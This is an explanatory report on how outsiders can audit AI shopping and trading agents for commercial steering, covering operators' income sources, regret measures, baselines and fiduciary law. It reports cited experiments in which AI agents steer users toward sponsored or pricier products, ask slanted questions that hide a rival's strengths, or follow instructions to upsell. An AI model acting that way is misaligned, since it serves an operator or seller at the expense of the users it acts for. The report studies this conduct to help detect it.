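# Auditing shopping and investing agents by their transactions

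## Agents that buy and invest for people, and who pays them

A shopping agent is an AI system that finds, recommends or buys products on a person's behalf. An investing agent does the same with shares and other assets. Most use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to software that searches shops, fetches prices and places orders. The company that deploys an agent is its operator. The operator may earn more from some of the agent's choices than from others, for example if it receives a commission on only some products.

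When people delegate authority to someone with different incentives, the delegate may betray them for its own benefit, as Erickson (2026) writes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The law addresses it for lawyers, physicians and investment advisers by imposing a fiduciary duty, which requires them to act in the client's best interest and disclose conflicts. Erickson notes that no such duty currently extends to conversational AI.

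An outcome audit is one way for an outsider to check whose interest an agent serves. The auditor looks at what the agent chose, what that choice cost and how it turned out, and doesn't need access to the model.

### One purchase

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched a payment system for its "dots" agents that lets some US subscribers ask ChatGPT to buy things for them, such as a coffee grinder for under $100. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the system as the first wallet that lets agents pay without the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase.

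The agent searches for grinders, compares them and chooses one. The user then reviews the item, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). The approval creates a record of what the user allowed. The card network issues a token, a stand-in card with its own number, security code and expiry date, which the agent uses to pay the shop. The shop keeps control of pricing, delivery and returns.

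Four parties can affect which grinder the user gets. The user sets the budget and can refuse the purchase. OpenAI, the operator, trains and instructs the model and decides which sources it searches. The platform, which is the shop or marketplace where the agent buys, ranks the listings, can sell sponsored positions among them, and can shut the agent out, as Amazon does. If the best grinder is sold only on Amazon, the agent cannot buy it. The seller sets the price and writes the description that the model reads. Sellers can also upload product feeds directly to OpenAI, which has published a guide for businesses that covers this.

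The approval step protects the user from a purchase they never wanted. It protects them less well from a poor choice among grinders they would accept, because they see the item, the total and the card but not the options the agent passed over.

### One share order

In late September 2026 the brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its about 29 million customers. The customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, funds a separate account for the agent and types an instruction. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) gives the example "Buy $200 of Ford stock".

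Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools available to outside agents that customers connect. Judging by that list, the agent next looks up Ford's ticker symbol and checks whether the stock trades in fractions of a share, since $200 will rarely buy a whole number of shares. It fetches a current quote, simulates the order to check for warnings, and places it. Robinhood then sends the order for execution, typically to a market maker, a firm that trades with customers from its own account.

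A setting determines whether the customer sees an order before the agent places it. Roberts describes confirmation as something users can opt for, while Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes trade approvals as on by default. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent can still trade without confirmation if the customer tells it to act without asking. The same page says all investment decisions are the customer's.

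Robinhood is both operator and platform here, and the seller is whoever supplies the shares, usually the market maker. OpenAI or Anthropic supplies the model. The agent has little room to steer the purchase, because the user has already named the stock and the amount. Only the timing, order type and price remain open, and the price depends partly on where Robinhood sends the order (US brokers owe customers best execution, a duty to seek the most favourable terms reasonably available). Robinhood also offers "Loops", standing instructions that let an agent check the market every morning or look for opportunities overnight. An agent running a Loop may choose what to buy and how often, which gives it more room to favour someone other than the user.

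### Recommending and buying

When an agent only makes recommendations, the user makes the final decision and may ignore the advice. Sales records then reflect both the agent's advice and the user's judgement, so an auditor needs to know what the agent suggested as well as what the user bought. When the agent completes the purchase under a general instruction, the agent chooses what to order, and the auditor can judge that choice directly.

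Products in late 2026 fall at various points between the two. ChatGPT Wallet asks the user to approve every purchase, though OpenAI expects users eventually to let it buy without approval, within limits on spending, category or period. According to *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase* (Chen, 2026), Google's "Buy for Me" completes a purchase automatically once a tracked product meets the user's price and brand conditions. It has been rolling out in the US since November 2025.

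AI probably still influences shopping mostly through recommendations. About 61 million US consumers start their product research with AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), yet 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's own website, where outside agents cannot buy. Amazon is building its own agent, while QVC lets agents complete purchases. Walmart has taken a middle course. When a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's own assistant, Sparky, takes over the basket. One purchase can therefore pass through two agents run by different companies, and an auditor who finds something wrong with it has to work out whose agent was responsible.

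Among brokers, Robinhood, eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect their own agents, while Schwab and JPMorgan block them. Before the September launch, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents they connected themselves. Roberts also reports that agents made nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform, which would be around 200 per account. The 30 million probably includes price checks and other requests as well as completed trades.

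### How the operators earn money

Advertising income has grown most visibly. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for US adults on its Free and Go tiers. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, alongside income from subscriptions, business customers and developers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026) reports over 100,000 advertisers by October. Just after Cyber Monday, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the annual rate at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holidays. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that this may be a seasonal peak.

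OpenAI states in *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The system matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads, and displays them separately with a label. According to the same announcement, the Pro tier has no ads. Wallet is so far available only to Pro subscribers, so if that policy still holds, users whose agents can pay see no ads. OpenAI would have a serious conflict of interest if it offered Wallet and showed ads to the same users.

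Other companies have made statements of the same kind. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, collected them from official documents as of May 2026:

| Assistant | What the company states |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads may appear below answers for eligible Free and Go users |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads appear below the answer; the whole conversation can trigger them |
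| Google AI Overviews | Ads can appear above, below and, in some markets, within the overview |
| Meta AI | Offers product discovery; conversations may shape ads across Meta's platforms |
| Perplexity | Sells products directly; advertisers cannot pay to appear in related products |
| Claude | No ads, no advertiser influence on answers, no unsolicited product placement |

Each entry is a company's account of its own conduct. It shows what the company has promised, which an audit can then test.

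OpenAI's earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, charged merchants a 4% commission on each sale. Retailers balked, few people used it, and OpenAI retired it in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Constantin, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now. Even a flat percentage would give an operator a reason to favor some products and shops over others. At 4%, the operator would earn $3.60 on a $90 grinder, $2.40 on a $60 grinder, and nothing on a grinder from a shop outside the scheme.

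Amazon and Walmart have a further interest in what shoppers buy, because they sell their own brands alongside those of other sellers and may keep a larger margin on them. They also gain when shoppers spend more. Walmart's chief executive told investors in April 2026 that shoppers who used Sparky spent roughly 35% more than those who did not. Owens and Law (2026) cite this remark in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, an opinion piece arguing for fiduciary duties on AI agents.

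The main types of income that might bias a broker's agent are payment for order flow and interest. Payment for order flow is money that market makers pay a broker for sending them customers' orders. It normally gives the broker a reason to welcome more trading, but agents may change how much the broker earns from it. The Information reasons that if AI systems trade on new information faster than people do, market makers will find their orders harder to profit from and may pay Robinhood less for them. Orders from agents with predictable strategies could be worth more. The publication adds that the firms involved probably cannot tell yet. A broker can also earn interest on cash that customers leave uninvested, so it gains when an agent holds back from investing. An auditor who suspects that a broker's agent serves the broker therefore has to decide which income to test for, because payment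 for order flow would encourage too much trading, while interest would encourage leaving too much cash idle.

Robinhood also charges customers the standard rate for the text its agents process, except with one cheaper model, which is free until the end of 2026. Its executives expect the charge to be negligible for most transactions, though a strategy that needs a lot of research could cost more.

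### Why test outcomes

The most direct check would be to examine the model's internals for the cause of its choices. Outsiders cannot do that with the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Robinhood uses, because the companies keep the internals private. Even access might not be enough, because the favouritism may lie outside the model, in the product feed, the shop's ranking, the operator's instructions to the model or the broker's routing of orders. For example, an inspector who fully understood Anthropic's model still would not know where Robinhood sends an order for Ford shares.

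Reading the agent's conversations is easier, at least for the operator. Robinhood (2026) says its support staff can review exactly what a customer asked an agent to do and what it did. That should settle a dispute about an order the customer says they never requested. It helps less with the grinder, because an agent that picked the $90 model for its commission could cite the same good reviews and quick delivery as one that picked it on merit. The model generates its explanation as it generates any other text, and a reason can be true of the product without having decided the choice, since the $60 grinder may have had equally good reviews and delivery.

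A third approach is to disclose conflicts of interest. Erickson recommends that a company that has taken money from payday lenders should say so when a user asks its agent about small-business loans. The warning is useful to that user, but it does not show how many recommendations the money changed, which could be none or half. Qiu and Mei therefore set separate requirements for establishing that an intervention took place and for estimating its influence.

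An outcome audit targets the estimate and can detect favouritism from any of these sources, provided it shows in the choices or prices. However, it reveals little about the mechanism. Qiu and Mei note that paid advertising, a platform's preference for its own products and manipulation by outside sellers produce similar observable effects, although each calls for a different remedy. Outcome audits also need many transactions, because a single overpriced grinder may be an honest mistake.

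### The statistics an auditor needs

Walmart's 35% figure shows why a simple comparison is not enough. People who use Sparky may have larger families, or may turn to it when planning a big shop, and would then have spent more without it. What matters is how much *the same shoppers* would have spent had Sparky not been there. That unobserved alternative is the counterfactual. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in these terms, as a difference between two probabilities:

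P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here *x* is a product, *u* is the user's preferences, and *c* is the situation. The first term is the probability that the agent recommends or selects the product with the commercial intervention π, and the second is the probability without it. Nobody can observe the same purchase under both conditions, so an auditor estimates the difference from many purchases.

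Suppose an auditor runs the grinder task 200 times, 100 with a commission on the $90 model and 100 without. The agent picks that model 60 times with the commission and 50 times without it. The null hypothesis is that the commission makes no difference and the gap of 10 percentage points is luck. The auditor calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, and by convention rejects the null hypothesis only if it would happen less than 5% of the time.

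A confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 audits. In this example, it runs from roughly −4 to +24 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the auditor cannot rule out luck, but they also cannot rule out a commission that shifts almost a quarter of purchases. With 1,000 runs on each side and the same percentages, the interval narrows to between about 6 and 14 points, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

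An audit can raise a false alarm by finding favouritism in an agent that has none, or it can miss favouritism that exists. Under the 5% convention, about one in twenty audits of honest agents will raise a false alarm. Statistical power is the probability of detecting favouritism that exists, and it depends on the size of the effect and the number of trials. If the commission raises the agent's rate of choosing the $90 grinder from 50% to 60%, an audit with 100 runs on each side will detect the change only about three times in ten, and an audit with 400 on each side about eight times in ten. A small audit with no significant finding therefore gives an operator very little evidence that its agent is impartial.

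## Define steering and the user's loss

An auditor can count how often an agent picks the $90 grinder to show that a commission changes its choices. The count doesn't show that the change hurts anyone, because some users may be better off with the more expensive grinder. The auditor also needs to measure what users lose from the change before calling it steering.

### Regret

Let U(x) be the value of option x to the user after paying for it, and V(x) what the operator or platform earns if the agent chooses x. The user's loss from a choice is its regret:

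regret = max U(x) − U(chosen option)

The maximum covers every option the agent could have chosen, including buying nothing. Suppose a user would pay up to $85 for the $60 grinder and up to $100 for the $90 one. After the price, the first is worth $25 to the user and the second $10, so an agent that buys the $90 grinder causes a regret of $15. That grinder also earns the operator a larger commission, which makes this a conflict case. An enthusiast might pay the same $85 for the $60 grinder but up to $130 for the $90 one. There is then no conflict, because the grinder with the larger commission is also the better buy.

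Whether there is a conflict thus depends on the decision as well as the shop. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) notes that in its nine mock marketplaces for testing shopping agents, the same ranking rule can favour the user's best option in one task and a worse option in another. An auditor therefore has to classify each purchase separately, and needs to know V for the options the agent passed over as well as for the one it bought.

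V often rises with an item's price. Many shopping sites charge sellers a considerable fraction of that price (*Querying with Conflicts of Interest*, 2026), so they earn more when users buy more expensive versions. V can also jump from one day to the next. Guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024), gives the example of a provider that pays a comparison site only if the site generates at least 1,000 applications in 14 days. On day 13, a site with 950 applications has a strong reason to send people to that provider, whatever terms it offers.

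### Three claims about a loss

An auditor who has measured regret might make any of these claims:

- The user lost something. Average regret is above zero.
- The loss rises when V favours a worse option. Average regret is higher in conflict cases than in comparable cases without a conflict.
- Removing the incentive removes the loss. If no option pays the operator or platform more than another, the extra regret in conflict cases disappears.

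A loss alone is almost no evidence of steering. Regret is never negative, so good choices cannot offset bad ones, and any agent that makes mistakes has an average regret above zero. When Li and colleagues switched off everything in their marketplaces that favoured particular products, agents from five model families still failed to buy the best product in 21.4% of runs. Some mistakes have no commercial cause. In one experiment, the same researchers asked an agent for a laptop with two qualities, such as low weight and long battery life, and changed only the order in which the request mentioned them. Of the laptops it had inspected, the agent bought the best on whichever quality was named first in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other.

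A loss that rises in conflict cases is much better evidence, since ordinary mistakes should not depend on who gets paid. But an agent can produce that pattern without responding to the incentive if, for example, it treats a high price as a sign of quality. When commissions are a percentage of the price, the products it overrates also pay the operator most. The user's loss will then be higher in conflict cases, and would stay just as high if the operator gave up its commissions. Only a comparison with the incentive removed can distinguish this agent from one influenced by commissions.

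The auditor must also remove the whole incentive and not just shrink it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had language models recommend flights for a booking company that earned commission from some airlines. They described each model's choices with an equation for the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that it would recommend the sponsored flight:

log-odds = α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁

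Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the other, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. A large β means the model responds strongly to the user's interest, and a large γ that it responds strongly to the company's. The intercept α captures a tendency to recommend the sponsored flight whatever the amounts at stake. Almost all the models had a moderate or high baseline tendency of this kind, while their response to the commission rate was less consistent. An auditor who cut the commission from 20% to 1% might therefore see little change and wrongly clear an agent that favours any airline with a sponsorship deal. (Models that already recommend the sponsored flight nearly every time also have little room to respond to a higher rate.)

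### Compare conflict cases with the rest

Suppose an auditor reviews 100 conflict cases and 100 comparable cases without a conflict. Average regret is $6 in the conflict cases and $2 in the others. An agent that was merely incompetent, overlooking good products and misreading reviews, would cost users about the same in both, so the $4 difference is evidence of steering. It adds up to $400 across the 100 conflict cases, half of the $800 that users lost in all 200 cases.

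Some of the difference could be due to chance. If regret has a standard deviation of $10 across purchases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about $1.20 to $6.80. With a standard deviation of $20, the interval would include zero.

A more serious problem is that the two groups may not be comparable, most importantly in how much the user stands to lose. An agent that chooses between two products by tossing a coin loses, on average, half the gap in value between them. If the gap averages $12 in the conflict cases and $4 in the others, its average regret is $6 in the conflict cases and $2 in the others, which an auditor could mistake for steering. An auditor can avoid this by designing tasks with equal gaps, much as the benchmark in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) strictly controls the difference in quality between options. With real purchases, the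 auditor has to match cases by gap or adjust for it afterwards.

The tasks also need to be equally hard. In the largest marketplace that Li and colleagues built, with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, a version of GPT-5.6 found the best product in 90% of runs when nothing favoured particular products. With the shop's steering switched on, it stopped at the first page in all 50 runs and never found the best product. If the best product tends to sit deeper in the results in conflict cases, an agent that stops early will do worse in them regardless of what its operator earns. Product types, users' instructions, dates and model versions should match too, as should any feature, such as a high price, that attracts the agent and goes with a high commission.

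The shop, rather than the agent's operator, may do the steering. In the CAVEAT experiments, the agents had no operator earning commissions. The shop alone favoured certain products, through sponsored positions, rankings, badges, urgency messages and late disclosure of costs, while the products and their final prices stayed the same. The share of runs in which agents bought the best product fell from 78.6% to 17.3%. Moving one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results was alone enough to raise the number of runs in which the agent bought it from 0 to 48 out of 60, even though agents had already looked at it in 45 of the 60 runs before the move.

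Sellers who offer the operator high commissions probably also buy sponsored positions in shops. If so, an operator that ignored its commissions could still show the same $6 and $2. The users would have lost the same money, but the shop and the sellers would have steered the purchases. An auditor can begin to separate the two cases by calculating V for both the operator and the shop, then looking for purchases where they would gain from different products. If regret is high when only the shop gains from a worse choice, and low when only the operator does, the shop is more likely to have steered the purchases.

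### Two users with the same record

All of this assumes the auditor knows U. Records of real purchases contain prices and products, but usually very little about what the user wanted. An example in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026; not the Li on the CAVEAT team) shows how much can be missing.

An assistant chooses between two pairs of headphones. Pair A costs $103 and scores 9, 4 and 6 out of 10 on three attributes. Pair B costs $114 and scores 4, 10 and 6. The assistant's responses suggest that the second attribute is comfort and the third is battery life, but the first is unnamed. Each user has a budget of $160 and a private set of weights that add up to 1. A pair's utility is its weighted average score divided by 10, minus a small penalty on the more expensive pair equal to the price difference divided by 400.

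| | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first attribute | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Weight on comfort | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Weight on battery life | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Utility of A | 0.760 | 0.530 |
| Utility of B | 0.525 | 0.801 |
| Regret if the assistant chooses B | 0.235 | 0 |

The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Both users truthfully answer comfort, and both get pair B. It is the best choice for User 2 but a poor one for User 1, who cares most about the attribute that the assistant never mentioned. The catalogue, question, answer and purchase are identical, so an auditor can't distinguish the two users from these records. Even a million more records of the same kind wouldn't show how many of the buyers resembled User 1. Li could calculate the regret only because he had assigned the weights himself. In his experiment, questions slanted towards a sponsored product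 reduced simulated users' utility in conflict cases but not in the others.

The agent's aims are also hard to infer from its choices. An agent that picks B may be serving a sponsor, or it may believe that this user cares about comfort above all. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, met the same problem in medical diagnosis, where different preferences can explain the same decision if the model's beliefs differ. They asked each model for its probability that the patient was ill, then estimated how much weight it gave each kind of error from the decisions it made. When asked directly, all the models they tested struggled to describe the priorities that fitted their own behaviour, so an auditor should not expect a shopping agent to describe its aims reliably.

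### Ways round unknown preferences

An auditor can still establish some losses without knowing the user's weights. The simplest method is to compare what the agent did with what the user explicitly asked for. For example, the user loses if they wanted a grinder under $100 and the agent bought one for $110 when suitable cheaper ones were available. Li and colleagues designed every CAVEAT task so that exactly one product met all the requirements and was also the best on every preference the user stated, such as a laptop that was both the lightest and had the longest battery life. That product is the right choice however the user weighs those preferences.

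Real requests rarely have a single right answer, so an agent can steer a user considerably while still meeting the request. Both grinders, for example, cost under $100. In Li's main test, which covered chairs, vacuums, laptops and tents, the assistant stayed within budget in all 40 cases, even after slanted questions, so an auditor who checked only budgets would have found nothing wrong.

An auditor can learn more by comparing the purchase with its alternatives to see whether it was dominated. An option is dominated if another available option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Choosing a dominated option is a mistake however the user weighs those respects. In the main test by Wu and colleagues, the sponsored flight was equivalent to the other one but cost nearly twice as much. The instructions encouraged models to favour the sponsoring airlines but did not require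 it, and 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. If two options differ only in price, the regret from buying the more expensive one is at least the price difference, and it is greater if a third option is better than both. The method also suits certain financial products, such as two funds that hold the same shares and charge different fees.

Most bad purchases are not dominated, though. User 1's headphones were a poor choice, but B beats A on comfort, so neither pair dominates the other. The more features an auditor records, the rarer dominated choices become, and a seller can escape the test by adding a trivial feature to an overpriced product. A sensible choice may also look dominated if the records omit something users care about, such as delivery time.

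In a special case, the same product is sold at two prices. If the agent pays $90 for a grinder that another shop sells for $82, the user has lost $8, assuming that delivery, returns and warranty are equally good. This is probably the easiest loss to explain to a court or a customer. But comparing prices doesn't test whether the user should have bought that grinder at all, so an agent that steers people to the wrong product and then finds the cheapest seller will pass. The auditor must also compare final prices. In one CAVEAT experiment, the search results showed a product's basic price, and only the product page showed the price of the version the user needed. One model made 35 inferior purchases in 60 runs, all of that product. An auditor who used listed prices could make the same mistake.

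When none of these methods settles the matter, the auditor can put bounds on regret. The idea is to consider every set of weights that fits what the user said, and find the one that makes the agent's choice look worst:

worst-case regret = max over possible weights of [max U(x) − U(chosen option)]

For the headphones, the answer "comfort" rules out only the weights that put battery life above comfort. The user might still care only about the first attribute, in which case the regret from choosing B is about 0.53, or only about comfort, in which case it is zero. The auditor can therefore say only that the regret is between 0 and 0.53, which isn't much use. If the user had also said that comfort matters more than the first attribute, B would be the better choice under every remaining set of weights, and the worst-case regret would be zero.

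Li tested how often such a bound is tight enough to be useful. He could find an option with a worst-case regret of at most 0.05 in 34 of 40 cases after a neutral question, but in only 16 after a slanted one. So an assistant that avoids asking about a rival's strengths makes a bad recommendation both more likely and harder for the auditor to detect. A wide bound is not evidence of a loss, however. In 16 of the cases with slanted questions, the sponsored product was the best, yet Li could find an option that met the 0.05 limit in only four of them. The calculation also assumes that users answer honestly and that the formula for utility is right. An auditor of real shoppers would have to defend both assumptions.

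### Loyalty and best interest in law

Lawyers would divide the $6 and $2 similarly, though they would not always need a loss to find fault. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that developers of AI assistants can owe users fiduciary duties, and distinguishes loyalty from care. Loyalty requires the fiduciary to act in the beneficiary's interests and not put its own or a third party's first. Care requires competent, informed judgement. The $2 that users lose without any conflict is a question of care, and the extra $4 is a question of loyalty.

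A fiduciary can also breach loyalty when regret is zero. In Lange's example, a trustee invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She has failed in her duty even if the trust makes money, because she had a personal stake in the decision. By that standard, an operator that instructed its agent to prefer high-commission grinders would be disloyal even to the enthusiast who was better off with the $90 model. An outcome audit would not detect this disloyalty, so an investigator would need the operator's instructions or other records of how it made its decisions.

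A failure of care may also become a failure of loyalty over time. Lange argues that relying on a poor measure of users' interests starts as a failure of competence, but can become disloyal if the developer knows about the failure and leaves it alone because correcting it would reduce engagement. The agent that mistakes a high price for quality seems to be a case where this could happen. Its operator may never have intended to steer anyone, but if the operator learns that the error costs users money and leaves it in place for the commissions, the defence of honest incompetence becomes much weaker.

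Consent also matters. As Erickson explains, the duty of loyalty allows honest mistakes but forbids a fiduciary to benefit itself at the beneficiary's expense without consent. Two users could have the same regret from the same commission, and only the one who never agreed to it might have a complaint. For now, this is mostly an argument about what the law should be. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) recommends a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of consumer agents, particularly in areas such as finance and healthcare.

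Under the CFPB's 2024 circular on steering in consumer finance, operators of comparison tools, including chatbots, could break the law by steering people to products for pay when those people reasonably relied on the tool to act in their interests. Evidence of harm would strengthen the case, but the ban on "abusive" practices did not require proof of substantial injury. In one of the circular's examples, a chatbot asks for a user's preferences and then presents a product as a "match" even though another fits them better. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the circular among the documents that the agency withdrew in May 2025, but the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final.

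The US rule on mortgages comes closer to an outcome test. It forbids a loan originator, such as a mortgage broker, to steer a borrower to a loan because it pays the originator more, unless the loan is in the borrower's interest. The CFPB's official commentary gives the example of a borrower who probably qualifies for a loan at 7% but whom the originator directs to one at 7.5% that pays the originator more. This breaks the rule unless something else makes the more expensive loan better for the borrower, such as a prepayment penalty on the cheaper one. If the two loans have the same terms, the originator may choose the one that pays it more, though a fiduciary who chose it for that reason might still be disloyal. The rule also applies only if the borrower takes the loan. An auditor of an agent that makes recommendations would want to count bad advice even when the user ignores it.

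The rule also treats originators as compliant if they obtain options from at least three lenders they regularly deal with and show the borrower suitable ones, including the loan with the lowest interest rate and the one with the lowest fees. The loans they show may all come from one lender. A borrower might choose badly from that list and have no claim against the originator. ChatGPT Wallet's approval screen would not meet a similar standard for grinders, since it shows the user only one item.

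Under the rule, whether a loan was in the borrower's interest depends on how it compares with others available through the same originator. Originators don't have to form relationships with new lenders to find a better loan. If a court applied the same reasoning to shopping agents, OpenAI would not be at fault when the best grinder is sold only on Amazon, which blocks OpenAI's agent, even though the user ends up with a worse one.

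## Choose the baseline

Auditing a shopping agent, like writing the mortgage rule, requires choosing a baseline. The auditor's choice of what to compare a purchase with can change the verdict from a loss to a gain.

Suppose an agent buys one model of kettle for many users. Several shops sell it new, and for now assume they all offer the same delivery and returns, so that any extra money spent is a loss to the user. Some of the shops pay the agent's operator a commission. The agent pays $52 on average, which the auditor could compare with four other prices:

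| Baseline | Average price | The agent's $52 by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Best offer available at that moment | $48 | $4 more |
| Same agent without the incentive | $49 | $3 more |
| Rival agent | $50 | $2 more |
| Users shopping unaided | $55 | $3 less |

The agent both helps its users and steers them. The operator could correctly advertise that the agent saves users $3 a kettle, and a critic could correctly reply that the commissions cost users $3 a kettle. Without the commissions, the agent would have saved users $6.

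### The best offer available

The $4 gap between the agent's price and the best offer is its average regret. To measure it, the auditor needs every offer at the moment of purchase, including stock, delivery charges and return terms. (For shares, the equivalent is the best quoted price.)

Some offers vanish before anyone can take them. If the $48 shop runs out of kettles a quarter of the time and the next-best shop charges $52, even a flawless agent would pay $49 on average. This agent pays the same amount without its incentive, so an auditor who used the $48 listing as the baseline would blame it for $1 that it could not have saved. But an agent that delays until a good offer expires has cost its user money. The auditor should therefore record the available offers both when the user makes the request and when the agent pays.

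Delivery and return terms can also explain a difference in price. If a shop charges $6 for returns and one buyer in ten sends the kettle back, the average buyer pays an extra 60 cents. Speed is harder to price, since someone whose kettle has just broken may happily pay $4 more to get a new one tomorrow. A cautious auditor can count only offers whose terms are at least as good as those of the offer the agent chose. The auditor will then miss some losses but won't mistake the price of better terms for a loss.

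The lowest price is the one most likely to be wrong. Among 50 listings, the cheapest kettle may be cheap because it is second-hand or because the shop never delivers. An auditor who searches more shops will find more of these errors, which make the agent look worse than it is. Checking the few lowest listings by hand, or buying from them, would catch most of the errors.

The auditor must also decide whether to count shops that the agent cannot use. If Amazon sells the kettle for $45 but blocks the agent, users pay $7 more than the best price on the market but only $4 more than the best price available to the agent. The operator has no control over the other $3. It seems best to report both the $7 and the $4. Neither figure is evidence of motive, since poor searching could leave the same gap.

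### The same agent without the incentive

The $49 baseline comes closest to isolating the motive. The average price falls by $3 when the commissions stop, so they cause $3 of the $4 regret. The remaining $1 comes from something else, such as poor searching or the shops' own rankings. To get this baseline, the auditor needs either the operator to switch off the commissions or a mock shop with matched controls.

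Switching off the commissions may not remove all of their influence. If an operator trained its model on past purchases that earned commissions, the model could have learned to prefer the shops that paid them, and it might keep choosing those shops when there is nothing to earn. If the average price then fell only to $51, the auditor would estimate the steering at $1 when it was really $3.

The comparison can also overstate what users would gain from a ban on commissions, because the commissions may pay for the agent. If the operator replaced them with a fee of $2 per purchase, users would pay $51 and save only $1. Steering would still have cost them $3 before the change, but most of that money would have paid for a service they wanted.

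### The user shopping unaided

An auditor needs the $55 baseline to judge whether the agent makes people better off, but it is hard to find out what its users would have paid on their own. As with Walmart's Sparky, a comparison with people who don't use the agent can mislead. In *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, a trial of algorithmic advice on health insurance, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019) found that the people they predicted would respond most to the advice were less likely to seek it. Randomly assigning who gets the agent avoids this problem.

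Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, randomly assigned 265 participants to shop with ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or a version of ChatGPT told to steer them towards more expensive products. Each participant had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they did not spend. People in the chatbot groups spent more than those who used search, and those using the version told to upsell spent the most, averaging over €1 more than the search group. Amazon's user ratings for the purchases did not differ meaningfully between the groups. Participants also found shopping with a chatbot harder than searching.

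Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini had no instruction to upsell, but their users still spent more than people who searched. Zac and Gal suggest this is because Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, while the chatbots favoured established brands, which often cost more. To isolate the effect of the instruction, an auditor would compare the upselling version with ordinary ChatGPT. Comparing it with search would count the chatbots' general tendency to favour established brands as an effect of the instruction.

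Star ratings are a rough measure of value because two T-shirts with the same rating can suit one person very differently. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) uses a better measure, based on the BDM mechanism, a payment rule that gives people a reason to state truthfully what something is worth to them. Its 362 participants, adults living in New York or New Jersey, used filters, a chat assistant or both to choose the live event they found most appealing. With such valuations, an auditor could tell whether a shopper who paid €1 more for a shirt actually preferred it.

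The $55 also leaves out the user's time. If finding the kettle takes 15 minutes and the user values their time at $12 an hour, shopping alone costs $58. This makes the baseline very lenient. An agent could pay $57 for every kettle, $9 above the best offer, and its users would still be better off than if they had shopped alone.

The average may also hide users who are worse off with the agent. Suppose half the users are good at finding bargains and would have paid $49 on their own, while the other half would have paid $61. An agent that pays $52 for everyone costs each bargain hunter an extra $3 and saves each of the others $9.

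Without a no-advice baseline, an auditor cannot tell harm from a failure to help. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which dominated the other. Compared with no advice, a chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the dominated fund lowered that share by almost 30. The two chatbots' results differ by about 50 points, of which almost 30 are harm relative to no advice and the rest is help that the second chatbot failed to give.

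The choices people would make alone depend on the options they have. Chalmers and Reuter (2020), in *Is conflicted investment advice better than no advice?*, studied an Oregon University System retirement plan that removed its brokers and added target-date funds, which typically hold a mix of shares and bonds and shift towards bonds as the investor nears retirement. They predicted which new members would most want advice, then examined what such people chose before and after the change. Before the change, the brokers helped these members take on market risk but recommended options that paid higher commissions. Afterwards, similar people invested mainly in the target-date funds.

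The brokers, like the kettle agent, both helped and steered. Their advice may have been better than none for clients who would otherwise have avoided shares, but it was expensive compared with target-date funds. Reuter (2015) testified to the US Department of Labor that the risk-adjusted returns of the brokers' clients were more than 2% a year below those of portfolios based on the funds. An earlier version of *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?* attributes part of the shortfall to broker fees, which averaged about 0.9%. Similarly, if a new price-comparison site let people find the kettle for $51 without an agent, an agent that kept paying $52 would cost them $1 more instead of saving them money.

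### A rival agent

Someone choosing between two agents will care most about the $50 baseline. The auditor obtains it by giving both agents the same request at the same time, from accounts with the same location and history.

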